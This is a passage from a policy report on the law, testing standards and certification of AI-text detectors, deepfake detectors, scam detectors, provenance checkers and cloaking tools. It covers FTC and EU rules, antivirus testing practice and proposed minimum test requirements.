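The Trump administration has told the FTC to avoid legal theories that burden AI innovation, and to review old orders that do. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that the agency has pulled back from cases about how people might misuse an AI tool but still pursues companies that lie about what their tools can do. The Workado order falls in the second group, and the current commissioners approved it. None of the other cases in DiResta's review concerns a detector or a cloaking tool.

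The FTC's clearest retreat was over Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against the company, reasoning that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it to deceive. That reasoning probably also helps companies that sell humanizers, but a company that advertises its humanizer as "undetectable" is still making a factual claim and needs evidence for it.

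In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal concerns how developers steer their models' outputs, whereas earlier FTC work on AI mostly concerned advertised capabilities. The proposal could still matter for detectors because, DiResta reports, it says that wrong outputs are not deceptive in themselves but that a company may break the law by misrepresenting how likely they are.

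### Britain and the European Union

British advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, under the industry code that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies. The ASA can order a company to withdraw an advertisement but can't fine it. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to rule on misleading practices without going to court and to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. On paper, this is a much stronger deterrent than an American order that carries no fine until the company breaks it.

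The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans claims that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. The national authorities that enforce it can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't provide enough. A true statement can also break the rules if its presentation misleads. This rule would fit Workado's case well, since its 98.3% was a real result for research abstracts. The directive also bans outright any false claim that a public or private body has approved a product.

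There appears to be no published British or EU ruling on the accuracy of an AI-text detector, deepfake detector or cloaking tool. The rules clearly cover these tools, but nobody can yet say how much evidence a regulator would require.

### Free tools and research prototypes

American law also applies to free tools. Workado's detector was free for its first ten months, and the FTC's charges cover claims from that period. Free users benefited less from the settlement, however, because the order requires notices only to subscribers.

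Whether these laws apply depends more on the maker's status than on the tool's price. The FTC Act mostly covers for-profit businesses, so the FTC probably couldn't act against the University of Chicago over claims on the Glaze website, though state law might apply. In the EU, non-profit bodies aren't automatically exempt. The EU's highest court ruled in 2013 that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covered a German public health insurance fund, so it could conceivably also cover a university that promotes a free tool to the public.

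A research paper that reports an error rate is not normally an advertisement, but a company that uses the same figure to sell a product is responsible for it. The FTC took no action against the Norwegian students, who had indicated in their model's name that it was for academic text and had published its poor results along with the good ones. This division of responsibility seems right because it lets researchers share unfinished tools without fear and stops companies from blaming them for claims the researchers didn't make.

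### Laws that require a checker or a mark

Two newer laws regulate the companies whose AI generates the content.

| | California's AI Transparency Act | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, after a delay from January | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for generators already on the market |
| Who must comply | Makers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Providers of generators, whatever their size |
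| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Marking | A hidden mark in the output, and a visible label that users can choose to add | A machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable as AI-made |
| Free public checker | Required | Not spelled out in the article; the code of practice covers it |
| Minimum accuracy | None | None |
| Outside testing | None | None |
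| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for small companies) |

Both laws describe quality in words rather than numbers. California's law requires the hidden mark to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent technically feasible". Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, also as far as is technically feasible, and allows for cost and the state of the art. The EU's voluntary code of practice is meant to make Article 50's requirements more concrete. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for more than one layer of marking, a free way for people to check content, and low error rates, but set no figure for those rates.

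It's therefore hard to say when a bad checker breaks these laws. If a regulator challenged Meta over the cropped images its checker missed in the Reuters test, Meta could argue that nothing better was feasible, and the regulator would need technical evidence to refute that. Meta's statement that the checker works even after cropping is simpler, because it is an ordinary factual claim and Meta needs evidence for it like any other advertiser.

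Neither law applies to an independent detector such as Pangram, to McAfee's Scam Detector or to Glaze. Another part of the EU AI Act might apply to some detectors. Under it, AI systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests are high-risk, and makers of high-risk systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. It is unclear whether this covers detectors for take-home essays. These duties start in December 2027, and the makers of education systems will assess their own compliance.

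### Before or after the sale

EPIC (2025), a privacy research group in Washington, asked the FTC to make Workado pass independent testing before it could advertise any accuracy figure. It argued that ordinary customers can't test an AI product, and that a company with a record of false claims shouldn't verify its own new claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made a similar request and also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined both requests, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough and that a company's evidence could include independent testing.

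The timing of the Workado case supports EPIC's argument. The claims ran from November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months after they stopped. Any student accused because of the detector's results in that time got nothing from the settlement. A company that expects to keep its revenue if the FTC catches it, and to be fined only for a second offence, has little reason to spend money on testing before it makes a claim.

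But requiring approval before sale would work badly for these products. Pangram, for example, changed its detector three times within a week in May 2026. A regulator that had to approve each change would either delay useful fixes or approve them without checking them. Approval also needs an agreed test, and a weak official test could do more harm than none, because a school might trust official approval more than an advertisement. The burden would be greatest for small makers and free tools.

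A better rule would require companies to publish the evidence for an accuracy claim when they make it, much as the FTC's analysis described. Under that rule, outsiders could have quickly discovered that Workado's figure came from research abstracts. Mandatory outside testing makes more sense for detectors that schools and employers use against other people. For a private scam warning, published evidence and fines for false claims are probably enough.

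## Standards and certification that could apply

American and European laws require evidence for an accuracy claim but don't say how to test a detector, so a certifier has to adopt an existing method or write one. Antivirus testing is the closest working model, because antivirus makers also update their software constantly while criminals keep looking for ways past it.

### The antivirus testing standard

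*AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) reports that AMTSO, the industry body for antivirus testing, adopted a draft standard in 2017 after several controversies over published tests. Laboratories now work to version 1.3. The following steps are from version 1.2, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (AMTSO, 2019), and some details may have changed since.

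1. The laboratory writes a test plan. It covers the types of product and threat, the method, the source of the samples, the scoring and whether vendors can dispute results.
2. The laboratory posts the plan on AMTSO's website or sends it to every vendor concerned, between five business days and two months before testing starts. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the laboratory may refuse.
3. Each vendor chooses a status. A "participant" must disclose any feature that prevents accurate testing and any way in which the tested product differs from the one customers get. In return, it can check how the laboratory has configured its product and comment publicly on the results. A vendor that declines is merely "included" and can comment only on why it declined. The laboratory can't charge extra for participant status.
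4. During the test, the laboratory must treat all products equally, and vendors must not change a product to influence the result. Ordinary updates can continue.
5. The laboratory may let vendors see the results early and dispute them. It can charge for this or limit it to participants, but it must tell readers if limited access meant that only some vendors took part.
6. The laboratory publishes a report that includes product versions, dates, funding, conflicts of interest and enough detail for another tester to run a similar test. AMTSO then checks compliance and posts the plan, each vendor's status and the comments on its website.

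AMTSO gives itself two business days for the final check, which is long enough to read the documents but not to repeat the test.

The third step would be especially useful for online detectors. AMTSO uses the term "golden sample" for a version that a vendor makes to do well in tests and doesn't give to ordinary customers. The maker of an online detector could do this invisibly, by recognising the tester's account and sending texts from that account to a better model. A participant would have to declare the difference. A careful laboratory would also open a second account under another name and compare the verdicts from the two accounts.

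AMTSO's public page *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Consumer Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight tested products. Only Avast and Norton, both owned by Gen Digital, chose participant status, while McAfee and five others were "included". AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with version 1.3. But the page gives 6 March as the date of both the notice and the start of the test, and version 1.2 required at least five business days between them. Either the rule has changed or there is a mistake that the compliance check didn't catch.

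### What compliance leaves open

AMTSO's standard governs how a laboratory runs a test but sets no pass mark for products, so a product that missed nine in ten threats could appear in a compliant report. AMTSO states in the document that the standard is "not intended to, nor does it, assure the accuracy of test results".

The standard also leaves room for vendor influence. *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2025), which the Polish laboratory AVLab wrote to comply with the standard, lets vendors withdraw after seeing initial test data. If AVLab and a vendor disagree about a result, they can agree to drop the disputed samples, withhold the product's results or publish them under an anonymous name. Vendors can enter once for free, but those that take part continuously pay a fee for detailed data and the right to use AVLab's logos and certificates.

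Under AMTSO's guidelines for scam tests, a laboratory that drops a test case after a vendor objects must drop it for every product. This safeguard can still help the vendor that objected. Suppose product A catches 80 of 100 scams and product B catches 90, including ten that A missed. If A's maker gets those ten removed, both products have caught 80 of 90. Laboratories should therefore publish scores both with and without the disputed cases.

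### Pass marks at AV-Comparatives

To earn an anti-phishing certificate from AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, a product must block at least 85% of phishing pages and pass a check for wrongly blocked sites. Eight of fifteen products qualified in AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Certification Test 2024* (2024). The laboratory kept the 85% mark in its *Anti-Phishing Certification Test 2025* (2025). According to a forum post by harlan4096, *Anti-Phishing Certification Test June 2026* (2026), it kept the mark again in June 2026, when it tested products on 275 phishing pages.

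AV-Comparatives' anti-phishing certificate covers less than many buyers probably assume. The *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* excludes romance scams, fake shops and investment fraud, so a vendor couldn't fairly use the certificate to support a claim of protection against scams in general.

Parental-control software has to meet stricter requirements. To be certified by AV-Comparatives, it must block at least 95% of adult sites and no child-friendly ones, and have no serious unresolved bugs. The laboratory lowered the threshold for adult sites from 98% in 2025, as its *Parental Control Certification Test 2024* (2024) had announced. Only one product passed in 2024. Four vendors entered in 2026 and two passed, according to the *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026), but the laboratory names only the products that pass. As with Homeland Security's anonymous results, buyers can't tell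 which products failed.

A "no false alarms" requirement means little without the number of sites tested. AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification 2026* (2026) reports a sample of 1,000 adult and 200 child-safe addresses. A product that wrongly blocks one child-safe site in 200 has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms on 200 such sites (0.995²⁰⁰). With 1,000 child-safe sites, its chance would be below 1%, so far fewer products would meet the same requirement.

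Luck can also decide whether a product near the 85% mark passes. A product that blocks 82% of phishing pages in the long run would pass a test of 275 pages about one time in ten. If its maker could try four times, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. AV-Comparatives allows one application a year for parental controls. A certifier of detectors should set a similar limit and judge false positives by the 95% upper confidence limit, as Marlow's testers did.

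Laboratories also disagree about what counts as a good result. AV-TEST (2026), a German laboratory, found that Kaspersky Safe Kids blocked 98.6% of adult sites on Windows and wrongly restricted 8.7% of age-appropriate content, a rate it called low. If the child-friendly sites in AV-Comparatives' test were similar, a product with that false positive rate would almost certainly fail it.

### Conformance for provenance records

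C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, certifies that a product creates or reads provenance records correctly. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and other documents, and answer questions from staff. If a product creates records, its maker must also describe how the product protects its secret signing keys. Accepted products go on a public list. Those that create records can then get a signing certificate that states one of two assurance levels, depending on how secure the product is.

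At first, C2PA relied on companies' own statements. Shortly before its conformance programme launched, Scott Perry, who helped set it up, said in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) that C2PA did not yet have a way to hold companies to the specification. He expected independent checks to come later. C2PA's *FAQs* now say that the programme's administrators vet each product, but the published steps are still mostly paperwork.

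The people who run the programme also work for companies that apply to it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, a Google employee co-chairs the task force that developed the programme, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level. There is no sign of favouritism, and the phone may well deserve its rating, but an outside certifier would avoid this potential conflict of interest.

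Even a perfect conformance check would leave out most of what the public wants to know. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) points out that a missing record can itself count against a file, but a conformance check doesn't measure whether users misread "no record found" as "fake".

### Three ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish general rules for laboratories and certifiers, as well as one technical standard that comes close to covering deepfake detection.

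| Standard | What it could certify here | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AMTSO's testing standard | That a laboratory ran a scam-detector test openly and treated vendors equally | Whether the scores are right, or good enough |
| C2PA conformance | That an app creates or reads provenance records correctly | Whether the content is true and whether the record survives sharing |
| ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories | That a laboratory is competent to run a named test and reports it properly | Whether that test resembles real use |
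| ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers | That a certifier is impartial and has rules for monitoring and withdrawal | Whether the requirements it applies are any good |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3, for biometric attack tests | How well an identity check resists masks, photographs and screens | Uploaded files, and fake video fed directly into the software |

Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body visits a laboratory, examines its staff, methods and records, and lists the tests it is competent to perform. Accreditation for one kind of test doesn't extend to another, so a buyer should check that the list includes detector testing. Even then, an accredited laboratory could run a test correctly but use only 50 outdated deepfakes. Buyers should also ask which standard "ISO-certified" refers to. AV-Comparatives uses the term for its certification under ISO 9001, a standard for quality management in any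 kind of organisation.

ISO/IEC 17065 would make the most difference to independence. It requires someone who didn't carry out the evaluation to make the certification decision, and it bars certifiers from selling advice to their clients. Under that rule, a laboratory that certified a scam detector couldn't also sell its maker help with improving it, a service that Artifact Security and AVLab offer alongside their tests. A certifier must also have procedures for suspending and withdrawing certificates. But someone else can write the requirements for certification, and even a scrupulous certifier can end up applying requirements that are useless.

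ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard behind many liveness tests. It sets no pass mark, so when a company says it "passed", a laboratory or another scheme set the mark. The standard's most useful idea is to report the miss rate separately for each kind of attack and give the highest one. Under this rule, the headline miss rate for the free image checker DecopyAI would be 100% instead of 52%, because it missed every HeyGen image. This would be a good rule for deepfake detectors because a forger can choose whichever generator works best, but it would need at least 100 images per generator.

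### Proposals for detectors and cloaks

In 2023, Alistair Knott and colleagues proposed that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its model's output before releasing the model to the public. This gives responsibility to the party best able to meet it, but a company has little control over what users do with a model they can download and modify. A detector that was reliable at launch could also become much less reliable once people learn to evade it.

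*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring companies to show at audit that their watermarks persist, survive alteration and can be independently verified. Those are sensible requirements for a certificate, although Article 50 doesn't require an outside audit. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) objects that governments often assume outsiders can verify watermarks, but most methods don't yet allow this. For example, checking text for SynthID requires the settings used to generate it, and Google provided those for deployed models only on application. Image checkers have since become much more open, but the objection still holds for text.

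*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) proposes certifying pictures instead of products. It argues that no detector can be expected to catch every fake as generators improve, but that a detector can limit itself to claims with a known error rate. The proposed detector would certify some images as authentic and abstain on the rest, which is much better than guessing. An auditor would still need to check the error rate against each new generator and measure how many genuine photographs get no certificate. If only one in five were certified, people might start to doubt the other four.

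Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) speculates that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on content that comes from known generators and hasn't been altered to fool them, and says that off-the-shelf image detectors do significantly worse. A certificate based on tests under those favourable conditions would have to state them prominently, because a fraudster can use a new generator or alter the file.

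There appears to be no published certification scheme for cloaking tools. A certificate could do harm, because people might take a statement about today's models as a promise that the picture will stay protected for as long as it exists. A certifier should therefore issue only a dated test report.

### A pass mark or a score

A pass mark is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether a product barely passed or did very well. It also applies one standard to all buyers, who may weigh errors differently. Publishing scores lets buyers choose for themselves, but few teachers will compare eight error rates before checking an essay.

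The certifier could combine pass marks with published error rates. For a text detector, it would set a firm limit on false positives, much like Jabarian and Imas's policy caps, and publish the miss rates without a pass mark. For a private scam warning, it could allow more false alarms but require a minimum catch rate.

The British government's planned framework for deepfake detectors will face the same choice if it is to set expectations for industry.

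### Secret or public samples

Vendors can train on public test samples, but if the samples are secret, outsiders have to trust the certifier's labels.

A reasonable compromise is to keep samples secret during the test and publish them afterwards, unless they contain private material. The certifier would need a new set for each test of an online detector, because the vendor receives every sample. Two full tests a year, each with 1,300 human essays by different authors, would require 2,600 new essays for a single language. Universities that use detectors could supply the essays from their archives, with the writers' permission.

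### Who pays

If vendors pay for certification and can choose the certifier, they have a reason to choose a lenient one. Commissioned reviews have the same problem. Government funding would avoid it.

Vendors could instead pay a fixed fee in advance into a common fund, which would assign a laboratory. The fee would be the same whether the product passed or failed, and the laboratory would publish every result. Small makers and free tools would need a lower fee or none. Some vendors would not take part, but buyers could press them to join by refusing to buy uncertified products. Large buyers could also fund the tests. If 100 universities each contributed $2,000 a year, they would raise $200,000, and the laboratory would work for the people who rely on its results.

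### Retests and updates

A year is too long between tests. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) gives results for nine security programs and six browsers in January, April, August and November. In January, eight of the fifteen blocked at least 85% of phishing pages, the minimum for the separate annual certificate. Two of those eight, Sophos and Webroot, were below 85% by April and did worse in each later test. Sophos fell from 86% to 69% over the year. Google Chrome fell from 70% to 41%, while Opera improved from 45% to 74%.

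The laboratory used new phishing pages in each test, so differences between the pages may explain some of the change in scores. But Avast's antivirus program scored 94% or 95% every time, so the pages probably did not just become harder. A certificate issued to Sophos in January based on these results would have been misleading for most of the year.

The certifier also has to decide whether a certificate stays valid when the vendor updates the product. Online detectors would rarely be certified if every update cancelled the certificate, but if no update did, a vendor could pass the test with one product and sell another. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, the maker describes each change and its likely effect. A minor change leaves the certificate in force, while a major one requires a new evaluation.

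That approach works less well for detectors, because nobody can reliably predict the effect of a change from its description. One of Pangram's bug fixes altered up to 3% of predictions. It would be safer to require a short automated test after any change to the model, the threshold or the wording of verdicts. If the new version passed, it would keep the certificate, and the certifier would publish the dates of the original certification and the new test.

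Even if a text detector hasn't been updated, the certifier should test it every month on a few hundred texts from new AI models and add the results, good or bad, to the certificate.

### When to withdraw a certificate

A certifier should suspend a certificate if the product fails a retest, or if its maker conceals a change or advertises more than the certificate covers. For tools that face an adversary, it should also act when a researcher demonstrates a reliable attack that needs few resources. It should notify existing customers of the suspension as well as updating its website. A school that has used an affected detector could then review any open cases that relied on its results.

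It is harder to withdraw trust from work already published. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could attach valid Content Credentials to a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all its certificates, including those used to sign honest photographs. When C2PA replaced its first list of trusted signers with a stricter one, it froze the old list on 1 January 2026, but files signed while an old certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older rules. Nikon's choice made sense because nobody could easily tell real records from false ones, while C2PA was only tightening its requirements.

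Withdrawing a cloak's certificate helps even less, since the pictures it was used on are already online. It can stop artists from relying on the tool for new work and gives them a reason to take down old work if they still can.

### How certification fails

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but let some clients keep describing it as a non-profit. It settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent how it certified companies.

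Visitors who saw the seal could not tell that TRUSTe had skipped a check. A certifier of detectors could prevent this by showing the date of the last test beside the seal and making the seal expire automatically without a new result.

The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. This may be because dubious companies had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the requirements weren't strict enough to keep them out. A weak certificate for detectors could likewise attract mainly products that couldn't persuade buyers any other way.

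In September 2018, NSS Labs, an American testing company, sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, ESET and Symantec under antitrust law. It alleged that vendors were using AMTSO's standard to control how laboratories tested their products, and had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow it. AMTSO denied this and said the standard was voluntary. NSS settled with CrowdStrike in 2019 and dropped the rest of the case later that year, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. NSS closed in 2020.

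The makeup of the published standard's working group might worry a laboratory. The standard names the group's fifteen members, partly to demonstrate its "openness and balance". Ten worked for companies that sell security products, two for testing laboratories, and three for either AMTSO itself or AppEsteem, which certifies apps. NSS is listed among the former members. The newer scam-testing guidelines were better balanced, with four contributors from laboratories, but neither document lists anyone from a consumer organisation.

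Vendors need to take part in writing a standard, but if they hold most of the votes, they could agree on rules that suit them all, such as the right to withdraw after seeing the test results. AMTSO reviews its standard every six months and accepts suggestions from anyone, but making a suggestion isn't the same as having a vote. A group that writes a standard for detectors should give vendors a minority of the votes and include schools, consumer organisations and people whom detectors have wrongly flagged.

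### Minimum requirements

The table combines the evidence on each kind of tool with existing standards, and no certifier has adopted it. The numerical limits are judgements, and someone with different priorities could reasonably choose others. Even if a text detector meets the limit, its score alone doesn't justify punishing a student, and the certificate should state this.

All the certificates should give the product's version and settings, the test date, who paid and where to find the full results, including failures.

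| Tool | What the certificate must specify | Minimum test | Requirement | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of AI-written text | Languages, kinds of text, minimum length, and how "mixed" verdicts count | 1,300 human texts, plus 600 by second-language writers, one per author; 600 AI texts from at least four current models; polished and rewritten texts | 95% upper limit on false positives below 0.5% in both human groups; misses published for each model and rewriting tool | After each change to the detector; monthly on new AI models; in full every six months |
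| Deepfake detector | Which media it examines, minimum length, and which generators the test covered | 600 genuine files and at least 100 fakes from each of six generators, both as originals and after ordinary sharing | 95% upper limit on false positives below 2%; misses published for the worst generator; share of files with no verdict published | After each change; every three months on new generators |
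| Scam detector | Kinds of scam and message, and whether it considers whole conversations | 600 live scams, including new types; 600 genuine messages from banks and couriers | 95% upper limit on false positives below 1% for those genuine messages; misses published for each kind of scam | After each change; every three months |
| Watermark or provenance checker | Which generators and file formats it covers, and since when | 600 new marked files for each kind of sharing; 3,000 genuine unmarked files; valid records from older devices; attempts at removal and forgery | 95% upper limit on false positives no higher than 0.1%; survival rates published; a negative result must not imply that a person made the file | When the checker or a covered generator changes; otherwise every six months |
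| Cloaking tool | Which AI systems and attacks the test covered, and the testers' time and budget | An adaptive test that includes AI systems newer than the cloak; human judges for style and voice; uncloaked work for comparison | No pass mark and no promise of lasting protection; results published for the worst-protected users as well as the average | Every six months, on the same cloaked files; at once if someone publishes a new attack |
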